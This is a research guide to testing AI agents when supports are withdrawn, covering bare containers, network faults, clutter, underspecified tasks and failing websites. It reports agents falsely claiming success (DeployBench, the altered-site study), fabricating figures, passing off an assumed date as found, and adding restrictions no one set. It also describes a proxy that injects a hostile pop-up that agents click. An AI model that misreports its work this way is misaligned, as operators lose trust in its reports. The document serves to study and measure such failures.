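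Kraishan's results help explain why partial and corrupted data go undetected. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

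An external check worked better. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the figures in the final answer with what the tools had returned, and had the agent revise answers that didn't match. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Once an error had appeared, the monitor also used a stronger model than any of the agents to check each step. A developer who reports the 56.3% figure should therefore list the monitor as a support.

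### Withdrawing several supports together

Removing one support at a time can miss the most important dependence, because one support may substitute for another. Suppose an agent can look up unfamiliar commands in installed manuals or on the web. It completes 80% of its tasks with both, 77% without the manuals, 75% without the web and 45% with neither. Removing both lowers the completion rate by 35 points, but the separate losses of 3 and 5 points suggest that neither support is important.

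Adding the separate losses can also overstate the combined loss. If the same tasks need both a network connection and an account on a remote database, removing either one may lower the score by 30 points, and removing both would still lower it by 30, not 60.

The number of tests grows quickly if every combination is tried, and five supports already have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A smaller plan needs seven conditions: everything present, each of the five supports missing in turn, and everything missing. The tester then adds conditions that remove both supports in any pair that look like substitutes for each other. If the loss with everything missing differs a lot from the sum of the individual losses, the supports interact and more combinations are worth testing.

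Losses also build up when a task needs several inputs. Suppose it needs five, the agent obtains each with probability 0.9, and it completes 80% of tasks once it has all of them. If success with one input doesn't affect the chance of getting another, the overall success rate is

0.9⁵ × 0.8 ≈ 0.59 × 0.8 ≈ 0.47

An agent that looks reliable at every step thus finishes fewer than half its tasks, compared with 80% when someone hands it the inputs. If a test withdrew only one input, the success rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, only 8 points lower than with all inputs supplied. Raising the chance of obtaining each input to 0.99 would bring the overall rate to 76%.

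This calculation assumes that the inputs fail independently, and the overall rate changes if they don't. If one expired password blocks all five inputs at once, the agent gets either all of them or none, and the overall rate is 72%. If the failures never coincide, one input is missing in half the runs, and the rate drops to 40%. The calculation is useful for planning, but the tester still needs to run the whole chain.

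### DuMateBench

DuMateBench, published in August 2026, combines missing software, failing services and cluttered folders in one test. Its 200 tasks come from real sessions on DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users. For each task, Niu and colleagues restored the files as they were just before a user made a request and combined the user's messages into one instruction. Most tasks mix several kinds of work, such as researching a subject on the web and writing a document.

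Each agent has 30 minutes to work in a bare container with two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. The container has general utilities but may lack the packages a task needs. When the run starts, three network faults occur for eight seconds each: address lookups fail, traffic slows and loses data, and some destinations become unreachable. Every 45 seconds after that, a program decides whether to repeat each fault, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.25. At least one fault recurs in about 73% of these draws (1 − 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75), and each repeat lasts between six and ten seconds. The agent's first attempt to extract text from an image also fails. The folders keep any irrelevant and outdated files the real user had.

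A checklist makes up 30% of the score and mostly covers whether the right files exist, open properly and contain the required content. The other 70% is an AI judge's assessment of quality. An agent can therefore score 80 without completing 80% of the tasks.

The researchers tested 20 pairings of five harnesses and four models. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the highest score, in the DuMate harness, and the lowest, in OpenClaw. They then added more clutter with the same model: backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content. At the highest level, this affected every file in the folder, up to ten per task.

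| Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Normal clutter | High clutter | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.08 | 25% |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.53 | 23% |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.45 | 13% |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.49 | 16% |
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.67 | 2% |

Hermes and Claude Code started within half a point of each other and about two points above OpenCode, but lost nearly twice as much as OpenCode. The scores in ordinary folders did not predict these larger losses. Because every run used the same model, the harness must account for much of the difference, but results from one model can't show that the ranking would hold for others.

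DuMate's small loss needs more caution, because DuMate is the researchers' own product and the tasks come from its users. Its developers may have spent years adapting it to this kind of folder. With Opus 4.8 and normal clutter, it also took an average of 1,039 seconds and 1.56 million tokens per task, compared with 464 seconds and 0.35 million tokens for Claude Code. Some of its steadiness may come from this extra work, and a test with equal budgets could show how much.

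A harness that copes with clutter may not cope with failing services. Niu and colleagues examined 50 incomplete runs each from DuMate and Claude Code, across all four models. They attributed 12 of DuMate's failures and 3 of Claude Code's to the environment or missing software. Misread requirements or context accounted for 7 of DuMate's failures and 18 of Claude Code's.

The scoring also barely distinguishes safe stops from silent failures. In one DuMate run, the agent couldn't reach its news sources and marked the affected sections of a company report "unverifiable". In another, it gave the size of a trading lot as 2,000 shares, when the source document gave 2,500. Both count as failures, but a reader of the first report would know what was missing, while an investor could act on the wrong figure in the second.

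Clutter is the only condition the researchers varied separately. Every run had the bare container and the network faults, so the results don't show the support gap for installed software or for a stable connection. A tester could measure both gaps by running the same 200 tasks once with the packages installed and once with the fault program switched off.

The network faults also leave the agent's connection to its own model intact. This helps isolate the effect of failing tools, because losing that connection would stop every harness in the same way. But an office that uses a remote model would also lose the agent if its internet connection failed, and DuMateBench does not test for that.

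## Test software agents that must find their own tools, data and task definition

Installed software is the easiest support to remove from a software agent, because the tester only has to give the agent a machine with no tools installed. Removing data or the task definition takes more thought, because the tester must decide what the agent can still find on its own and whether anyone will answer its questions.

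### Turning a bare machine into a working one

Someone who downloads a project from a site such as GitHub has to install the right version of its programming language and the packages it relies on, and often a database or background service, before it will run. Two packages may need different versions of a third. An agent doing this work reads the project's instructions, tries an installation, reads the error message, changes something and tries again. It also has to decide when the machine is ready, and many agents get this wrong.

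*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, 93 set-up jobs in a bare Linux sandbox. Each job came with a description and a command that tests whether the set-up works. Success rates ranged from 38.9% to 57.4% for setting up code projects. For local databases they ranged from 20.0% to 53.3%, which is only three to eight successes in 15 jobs. Agents left out development tools, followed restrictions that weren't in the task, and made changes that would have been lost when a person took over the machine. Compared with an efficient human, 38% to 89% of their actions were unnecessary.

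*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, describes a failed SetupBench run in which the agent had to set up Prometheus, a program for monitoring servers. The agent kept switching between installing the Go language, building the program, downloading packages, changing network settings and clearing locked files. Many attempts ended in a timeout or a failed download, and only 18.8% of its efforts to recover from errors worked. The survey attributes the failure to the lack of a stable strategy. That may be right, but a tester who sees repeated download failures should check whether an installation known to work also fails on the same network before blaming the agent.

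*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on far more projects, 994 in all, with lighter checks. For the 329 Python projects, it counted packages that the code refers to but the agent had not installed. For the 665 Java and Kotlin projects, it checked whether the code compiled. The best agent used GPT-4o and set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the Java and Kotlin projects. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are out of date.

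The choice of projects also kept the scores low. The researchers had removed the 62 Python projects and 309 others that a simple fixed script could set up. If they had kept those projects and the agent had set them all up, its success rates would have been about 21% and 52%.

### When an agent wrongly believes it has finished

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test. The agent receives a research paper, its code and a new cloud computer that lacks even the drivers for its graphics processor. It has between 10 and 60 minutes to prepare the computer for one of the paper's experiments. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of that experiment and checks the output. For each of the 51 tasks, the researchers wrote a reference installation that passes the hidden check, so every task is possible.

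With OpenHands as the harness, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%. The two weakest models, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4-mini, passed 11.8% and 7.8%. On a machine prepared with the reference installation, the experiment runs in all 51 cases, so the support gap for GPT-5.3-Codex is 49 percentage points. A better harness or one of the stronger models released since could narrow it.

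The five models failed 181 times in total. In 102 of these runs the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported that the set-up had succeeded, so about a third of all failures were silent. GPT-5.3-Codex falsely reported success 12 times and passed 26 tasks, so at most 68% of its success reports (26 of 38) were true. Reports of partial success were much more reliable. The hidden check failed in 32 of the 33 runs where an agent stopped early and reported partial success.

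Most of the agents that stopped too early had tested the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.3-Codex had to prepare a computer for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model efficiently. It installed the method's own package, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The AdaLoRA paper's experiment crashed immediately because it adapts a real language model, which requires other packages that the agent hadn't installed.

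Agents seldom noticed this kind of mistake, and a weak scoring program would miss it too. Wang and colleagues found that 99 of the 181 failures passed a general check for crashes and missing packages but failed the check written for that experiment. A benchmark with only the general check would have counted those 99 as successes.

Another task uses SILT, a data-storage system from 2011 whose code no longer compiles on a modern machine. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the easy parts but could not replace an outdated library, so it stopped safely and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a 52-line file that translates the old library's commands into modern ones and changing eight other files.

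### Changed machines, wrong instructions and missing manuals

A machine that was ready last month may have changed since. In the paired tests by Singh and colleagues, the model that did better on ordinary tasks did not always do better after a change. On the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini completed 94.5% of the ordinary tasks and 61.9% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 89.4% and 74.2%. When the researchers trained a model on altered environments, it improved on ordinary tasks and on altered tasks it had not seen before.

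Installation guides can also be wrong. *Process-level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* presents EnConda-Bench, which inserts faulty commands or confusing steps into a correct guide. It scores the agent's progress at each stage as well as the final result, so testers can distinguish an agent that didn't notice the bad step from one that noticed it but couldn't fix it.

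A working tool is of little use to an agent that lacks instructions for it. *Claw-Anything* (2026) simulates several months of a person's email, calendar and other services, and has an agent work as that person's assistant. One comparison tested the agent with full instructions for every tool in the prompt, and with only brief descriptions, so that it had to look up the rest.

| Model | Success with full instructions | Success with brief descriptions |
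|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 29.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 22.7% | 10.0% |

This is close to a proper withdrawal test, because the full instructions remained available to any agent that looked for them. Without long tool instructions in the prompt, three of the four models lost more than 12 points. Qwen3.6-27B lost one point and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16, though Sonnet still finished ahead. Such instructions are easy to overlook in an inventory because they look like part of the harness.

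### Finding data and the service that supplies it

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 437 tasks in which something the agent needs is missing, untidy or wrong. In 182 of them, the agent has to find or combine tools. In 57, it has to clean a dataset before analysing it. In the other 198, it has to identify something, such as a film, from a vague or partly mistaken description. The agent starts with general tools, including a web browser, a search engine and a program for running code, and has access to the open internet.

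GPT-5 scored highest, with 46.15% averaged over three runs, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 37.17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.67%. All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The design of the tasks is more useful to a tester.

In one task, the agent must obtain all available annual figures for China's gross domestic product (GDP) in US dollars, build an ARIMA model, forecast the 2023 figure and calculate the error. An ARIMA model predicts the next value in a series from recent values and recent forecasting errors, usually after converting the series into year-to-year changes. The task has five steps.

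1. The agent has to realise that single figures from search results are not enough, and that the World Bank publishes the whole series in a form that a program can download. Nobody tells it so.
2. It has to choose a series. The World Bank publishes GDP both in current dollars and in constant dollars, which remove the effect of inflation, and "in US dollars" fits both.
3. It downloads the figures, checks them for gaps and sets 2023 aside. If it forgets to do this, the model will have seen the number it is supposed to forecast.
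4. It chooses the model's settings, which are the number of past values to use, the number of past errors, and how many times to take differences between years.
5. It makes the forecast and subtracts the actual figure. A forecast of $18.5 trillion against an actual $17.8 trillion would be an error of $0.7 trillion, or about 4%.

An agent that receives a finished table of GDP figures can skip the first two steps and most of the third. The remaining work is ordinary statistics, which language models have been good at for some time. The first three steps are also where a mistake can still produce a plausible answer.

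The request as worded doesn't specify the series, the settings or the form of the error, so two competent analysts could reach different answers. Official figures also change. China's statistics office raised its estimate of 2023 GDP by 2.7% in December 2024, so a tester using an answer key from before that date could mark a correct agent wrong. A tester who lets agents use the live internet should therefore save a copy of the data on the day of the run.

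### The size of the gaps in AgentGym2

Xi and colleagues also ran easier versions of some tasks in which they restored one kind of support. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Support | GPT-5 with | GPT-5 without | Gemini 2.5 Pro with | Gemini 2.5 Pro without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key information stated, not left in files | 61.67% | 49.60% | 33.33% | 18.67% |
| Required tool supplied | 53.57% | 46.78% | 33.33% | 26.90% |
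| Request free of mistaken details | 48.15% | 40.74% | 27.78% | 25.00% |

Each kind of support helped both models. But GPT-5 still failed almost half the time even when people supplied the required tool, so finding the tool was only part of the difficulty.

The two conditions in the first row probably did not cover the same tasks, so the comparison needs caution. The figures of 49.60% and 18.67% match 186 and 70 successes in 375 runs, or three runs of each of the 125 tool-combination tasks. No whole number of successes in 375 runs gives 61.67%, but 37 out of 60 does, which would fit three runs of 20 tasks. If the supported condition covered only 20 of the tasks, part of the 12-point gap may come from which tasks were included. Reporting the number of tasks beside each percentage would have made this clear.

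One failure involved a dataset on doctors and immunisation. The cleaning instructions mentioned that some countries had dropped out because their missing values could not be inferred. The agent had not explored the data enough to see which values could be inferred, so it deleted every row with a missing value, which left one of the resulting tables empty.

In another task, the agent had to find a Stanford course in the term whose first class fell on a Monday in January. Its web tool returned a start date marked as "assumed" from the usual calendar. The agent reported the assumed date as one it had found, continued with the wrong term and solved a problem from the wrong assignment. This kind of error is easy to trace in a log that includes the tools' replies, but it would look like a simple mistake from the final answer alone.

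The standard prompt in *AgentGym2* also gives the agent some help. It includes instructions to read all README files (the instructions that accompany a dataset or project) before acting and to try another method when one fails. It also includes a statement that an answer exists, which nobody can promise in ordinary work. An agent that knows an answer exists has good reason to keep searching, but also to give a doubtful answer when it should stop. A tester could delete that statement and add some tasks that have no answer.

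### Asking, guessing or stopping

When a request lacks a necessary detail, an agent can ask for it, guess or stop. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies the response more precisely: the agent asks and waits, continues while asking, continues on an assumption it declares, continues on one it doesn't declare, or silently leaves out the part that depends on the missing detail. Judges score the agent's first response to the first missing fact that could change the result, so they don't argue about what happens later.

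When an agent guesses which month the health office's monthly screening report should cover and writes "I assumed you meant October", the reader can correct the guess. If the agent gives the October figures without stating this assumption, someone may send them to the ministry as September's.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests agents under three conditions: the full task, a damaged description with the chance to ask questions, and the same damaged description with nobody to ask. The support gap for the missing details is the drop in performance from the first condition to the third. The difference between the second and third is how much of that gap the agent closes by asking. In some failed runs, agents never asked for the missing sorting rule and put an object into a different box from the one they had chosen with the full description.

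*LHAW* (2026), which removes information from the instructions for long tasks, points out that an agent can sometimes work out what is missing by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. This is a legitimate way to obtain inputs and deserves credit. The tester should therefore note for each deleted detail whether the agent could find it in the environment, infer it or learn it only from a person.

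Recent models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a bad measure of whether it recognises what information it lacks.

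Even when agents on the information tasks asked about an omitted requirement, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when they worked from the original request. The simulated user may explain part of this gap, because its answers limited what agents could learn by asking. Before running such a test, it makes sense to ask the simulated user the ideal question and check that the reply contains the missing detail.

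*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents could gain from answers to clarifying questions. It separates missing information, such as a request for "the report" that doesn't give the month, from ambiguous information, such as a request for "the northern clinics" in an office that uses two definitions of the north. Clarifying an unclear goal raised success by an estimated 15.3 points on average. Before clarification, agents did 12.5 points worse when goal information was missing than when it was ambiguous, but afterwards they did 5.0 points better. Missing information is probably easier to notice, and so to ask about, than a phrase with two meanings. The gains also varied a lot between harnesses, so anyone testing clarification has to report which harness they used. The paper estimates these gains from matched runs with full instructions, so they would be smaller with a real user who gives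 vague answers.

Clarification can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested four models on 84 underspecified tasks, supplying correct clarifications at fixed points in a run whether or not the agent had asked. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the run, by which time the agent had presumably committed to a plan. Information about inputs remained useful until about halfway through. If the only person who can answer is in a meeting, the agent may have to choose between waiting and doing the wrong task.

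Each answer takes a person's time, so the tester should count it as an intervention and record how long the agent waited for it. An agent can also ask too many questions. In *Claw-Anything*, Claude Opus 4.7 was more prone than other models to request clarification excessively. An agent that asks about every detail may succeed often because its user has done most of the thinking.

### Work that nobody has requested

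A personal assistant sometimes has to act without being asked, for example when a new flight booking clashes with a meeting. *Claw-Anything* has 200 tasks, including some of this kind. In these, the agent periodically checks the person's accounts and has to suggest something useful. The success rate was 25.9% on requested tasks and 6.7% on unrequested ones. GPT-5.5, the best model on the full set, completed 34.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.0% on all three attempts.

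The two groups contain different tasks, so the 19-point difference does not measure the support gap for a request. To measure that gap, a tester would take a task such as "move Thursday's meeting, because I'll be on a plane", delete the request, and leave the calendar and the booking unchanged.

In another comparison in the same work, the researchers removed the record of the person's past activity, and success on the affected tasks fell from 21.0% to zero. Success was also zero when they removed the tools that connect several services. Many of those tasks depend on what was removed, so these results show only that the information and tools were necessary. But success also fell as the activity record grew longer, because the agent had to find the few relevant events among months of irrelevant ones.

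### Why a harder exam doesn't identify the cause

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks from 55 fields, from law to manufacturing. More than 250 experts helped build them from projects that professionals had already completed. OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, but it fully passed only 23.3% of the exam's 105 Linux tasks.

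The exam supplies much the same support as the easier benchmark. The agent finds its input files in one folder and the professional software already installed in another. Experts have written the task description, and engineers have tested the task. None of the drop of almost 59 points can come from having to find files or install software, so the drop doesn't show that agents depend on curated environments.

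The two benchmarks differ in at least three other ways: the exam's tasks are longer, they require specialist knowledge, and the 23.3% counts only perfect results. The scoring method makes a large difference on the easiest group of Linux tasks, where Codex fully passed 37.2% but averaged 68.3 out of 100. In many tasks, the score drops to zero if one precondition fails, for example if a cutting path would make the machine's tool collide with something.

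The researchers also examined the failures of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. They attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they thought reflected a lack of specialist knowledge. That explanation is reasonable, and a tester could check it by giving the agent a page on how professionals usually do the job and rerunning the same tasks. If the success rate rose sharply, the tester would add written know-how to the inventory of supports.

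### Messy tasks and the review of code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to separate the messiness of tasks from their length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues rated tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors that distinguish real work from tidy tests. The factors include whether the agent has to seek out information, works in a changing environment, can make irreversible mistakes, has limited resources, and isn't told how the task is scored.

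They then predicted each task's success rate from the time a skilled person needs for it, and compared the predictions with the agents' actual results. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than predicted. Over time, though, agents had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy tests. No task had more than 8 of the 16 factors, so the study did not cover the messiest kinds of work.

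Messy tasks may also be hard for other reasons, so a tester could add one of the factors to an existing task, for example by limiting the number of attempts.

Automatic scoring is another support that real work often lacks. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in about 38% of cases. People reviewed its work as the projects' maintainers would and found none of it ready to use as is. The code often did its main job but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written. A person would have needed less than half an hour on average to bring a passing solution up to standard. The agent's work therefore had value, but the inventory should include the person who finishes it.

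Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost two years old, so its result can't be assumed to apply to current models, but the method is still sound. A team that plans to use an agent's code should have a maintainer review a sample of the solutions that passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them, and record how many minutes each one takes to fix.

### Freelance projects, with a brief, files and a judge

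The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and had people judge whether an agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. Sun and colleagues report that the index has about 250 projects, each taking a person hours or days. In October 2025, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

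A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that agents have become much better at whole projects, not only at short exercises. It also shows how quickly a low score can go out of date. Because people judge the results, an agent can't succeed just by satisfying an automatic test.

The clients still provide the files and a written brief, so someone has already worked out what they want. A human judge then decides whether the result is acceptable, as the client would in ordinary business. The freelancers had the same brief and files, so the comparison between agent and professional is fair for this kind of project. The index leaves out work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring, so it doesn't measure how well an agent would get a brief from a client who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

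A tester could use the same projects to measure the value of the first two supports, the brief and the files. The tester would replace the client's written description with the one or two sentences a client might say in a first phone call, and have a person available to answer questions. The tester would also move one of the files to a shared drive that the agent has permission to search. The tester should keep the judge and have a few professionals do the projects with the same reduced support.

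## Test web agents on live and failing sites

A web agent depends on website owners, with whom it has no contact, to keep servers running and pages in a layout it can read. Owners can stop doing this without notice. They may redesign a page, cover it with a consent banner, or add a bot check, such as a CAPTCHA, to keep out automated visitors. Many benchmarks for web agents leave out these obstacles, and those that include them give the tester much less control.

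### Clones, frozen copies, live sites and proxies

A clone is a working imitation of a website, hosted on a server the tester controls and used as a sandbox for web agents. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, includes clones of a shop's management pages, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. REAL, another benchmark, imitates Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn under invented names.

A frozen copy is a set of pages saved from a real site. It looks like the site did when the pages were saved, but the agent can only follow paths that someone saved. On a live site, the agent sees whatever the owner is showing visitors at the time. A proxy is a program that passes traffic between the agent's browser and either kind of site, and it can alter that traffic.

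| Condition | Clone | Frozen copy | Live site | Proxy in front of a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing layouts | Only if the tester builds several versions | No | Yes, without notice | Can alter pages |
| Consent banners and pop-ups | Usually missing | Only if saved | Yes | Can add them |
| Regional versions | Usually missing | One region | Yes | Same as the site behind it |
| Delays and outages | Rare | No | Yes, at unpredictable times | Yes, on a schedule |
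| Bot checks | No | No | Yes | Same as the site behind it |
| Repeatable next year | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a clone or frozen copy |

According to *WebForge* (2026), tests on cloned sites without pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays systematically overstate how robust agents are. But tasks on live sites can stop working over time. *WebForge* cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks written for real websites had expired within a year.

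Clones of popular sites may also make agents look more capable than they are, because the layouts are familiar. For *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built controlled versions of five less common applications, including a circuit designer and a video editor. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without special expertise completed over 80%. The tasks also require 3D reasoning and close attention to images, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

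### How WAREX makes a working site fail

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy between the agent and the sites of three existing benchmarks. Encryption would normally stop the proxy from reading the web traffic, so the tester first sets up the test machine to trust the proxy. The proxy then holds one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site.

When the agent requests a page, the proxy checks a script that specifies a type of fault and when it should occur, such as the first time the agent opens a certain page, every third time, or at random. The proxy either passes on the site's reply unchanged or replaces it with a faulty one. Neither the agent's code nor the site's has to change, so the method also works on benchmarks whose code is secret.

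Kara and colleagues used three faults. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and showed an error page. For a server error, it returned the standard error code, 500. For the third, it delayed a page's scripts by ten seconds, so some buttons and images looked broken or didn't appear. A person would normally refresh the page in all three cases.

Each benchmark was run under seven conditions: without the proxy, with the proxy but no fault, with each of the three faults, and with the network error and the server error again after adding an instruction to refresh the page. The run with the proxy but no fault is the right baseline because the proxy itself made runs about 10% slower, though it did not lower success rates. All the main runs used GPT-4o, with a different agent for each benchmark.

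| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (660 tasks) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (112 tasks) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (643 tasks, live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The instruction recovered almost all of the loss on WebVoyager. On WebArena, it recovered 39% of the loss from network errors and 52% of the loss from server errors. On REAL, it led to one fewer success in one case and two more in the other, out of 112 tasks, which is noise. The WebVoyager result needs some caution because the paper's text gives the gain under server errors as 0.25%, while its table shows a rise from 30% to 41%.

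On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network error, because the agent declared the task infeasible as soon as it saw the error page. The agent was at least honest about failing, but refreshing the page could have saved many of these runs. The harness also affected the outcome. WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which probably explains why server errors reduced its performance comparatively little.

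Slow scripts had no consistent effect. Success on WebVoyager rose slightly, perhaps because live sites load so many scripts that delaying a few makes little difference. How well an agent tolerated delays also depended on the software that controlled the browser. Agents that used Playwright did noticeably worse once delays exceeded five seconds, while the agent that used Selenium got worse only beyond 30 seconds. A tester who changes this software between two runs could easily attribute its effect to the model.

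The proxy can also add hostile content. On REAL, Kara and colleagues inserted a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 97% of tasks, and the most cautious of the three models tested clicked it in 87%. A site owner who keeps such pop-ups off the page is therefore also supporting the agent.

### Newer models on altered sites

The WAREX success rates are mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4o, an old model. Yin, Guan and colleagues later tested much newer models against a broader set of faults in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026). They ran 519 tasks on seven cloned websites, once on the ordinary site and once with a single change to the site's content, its stored data, its network replies or the page in the browser. Each change had to be one that a competent user could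 notice and work around. The scoring program checked only the data on the server after the run.

The six browser agents lost 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points, averaging 22.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. People who tried 140 of the tasks lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated a task immediately.

Of the common faults, the most damaging was a false confirmation, in which the site displayed a success message but the server had changed nothing. Agents failed 70% of these runs. An agent can catch the fault by reloading the page and checking for the change, which takes a person a few seconds. Across all the faults, 75% of the agents' failures ended with the agent declaring the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished on altered sites had failed, so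 an operator who relied on these declarations would have been wrong more often than right.

It's unclear whether newer agents have learned to cope with slow and unreliable pages. In the group of tasks that mainly required patience, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing and GPT-5.4 lost 4 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 24. The group is also small. Every pass rate in it is a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 tasks, so one task moves the result by 4 points. Temporary errors also appear among the tasks that required the agent to back up and try another way, where every model lost at least 25 points. Rerunning WAREX with current models would answer the question better.

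*StressWeb* (2026) also disrupts websites and reports each model's results by type of disruption. This breakdown is more useful to a buyer than a single average, because a company whose internal site is slow but never changes can ignore the results for redesigned pages.

### When a site changes its design

Redesigns are harder to inject with a proxy, because they can change the order of steps as well as the look of a page. Ishmam and Marino (2026) instead built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop for *TIMEWARP*, most modelled on different eras of web design. One old version has the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 task goals are the same in all six versions.

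An agent that read the page's underlying code was fairly steady. With the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B, it succeeded on 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks, depending on the version of the site. When the same model worked from screenshots with labels on the elements it could use, its success rate varied more, from 2.6% to 21.4%, probably because redesigns change a page's appearance more than its code. People succeeded about 97% of the time.

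Training on one design made the dependence worse. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the oldest version scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, which has a modern design, down from 18.8% before training. Training on five versions raised its score on the sixth, which it had not seen in training, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

These were all small open models, so the scores can't be applied to the best commercial agents. The comparison is still useful for a company that trains an agent on its own website. If the agent has seen only the current design, the company should test it on a new design before launching it, or plan to retrain the agent.

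### What an audit of WebVoyager found

The WebVoyager benchmark tests agents on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. Developers have often used it to advertise their agents. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check each of the benchmark's 643 tasks and compared how earlier evaluations had run them. They list 11 shortcomings, some in the wording of the tasks and others in how evaluators ran and scored them.

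More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and many have become impossible as written. Evaluators moved the dates forward, often without saying how. A stay next week is easier to find than one in eight months, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Other tasks ask for businesses that are "open now", so the answer depends on the hour and time zone of the test. About 15% of the tasks are so easy that a model could probably answer from memory or with one search.

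Some instructions are also ambiguous. One task tells the agent to "book" a hotel when the task's author only wanted it to find one. Most tasks don't require the agent to stay on the site where it starts, so an agent that gets stuck on a recipe site can look for the recipe elsewhere. That may be fine for a home cook, but the agent's score would be misleadingly high for an office that restricts its agents to approved sites.

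The audit compares 11 published results. Three counted bot checks and similar blocks as failures, and the other eight don't specify how they counted them. Eight of the 11 also omit the country where the agent ran, although location can affect a site's language, its menus and whether a consent banner appears.

Evaluators had also changed the task list. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, reported a score of 89% after removing 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. That score is about 523 successes on the remaining 588 tasks. If the agent had failed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full set would have been 81%. The developers also had people recheck the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, but not those it had marked as successful, so the rechecks could only raise the score.

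Akkil and colleagues then built a revised set of 535 tasks. Each task specifies the site to use, and a script fills in dates a fixed number of days ahead. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent from 2025, completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. Most sites have only 35 tasks, so the Booking.com figure has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

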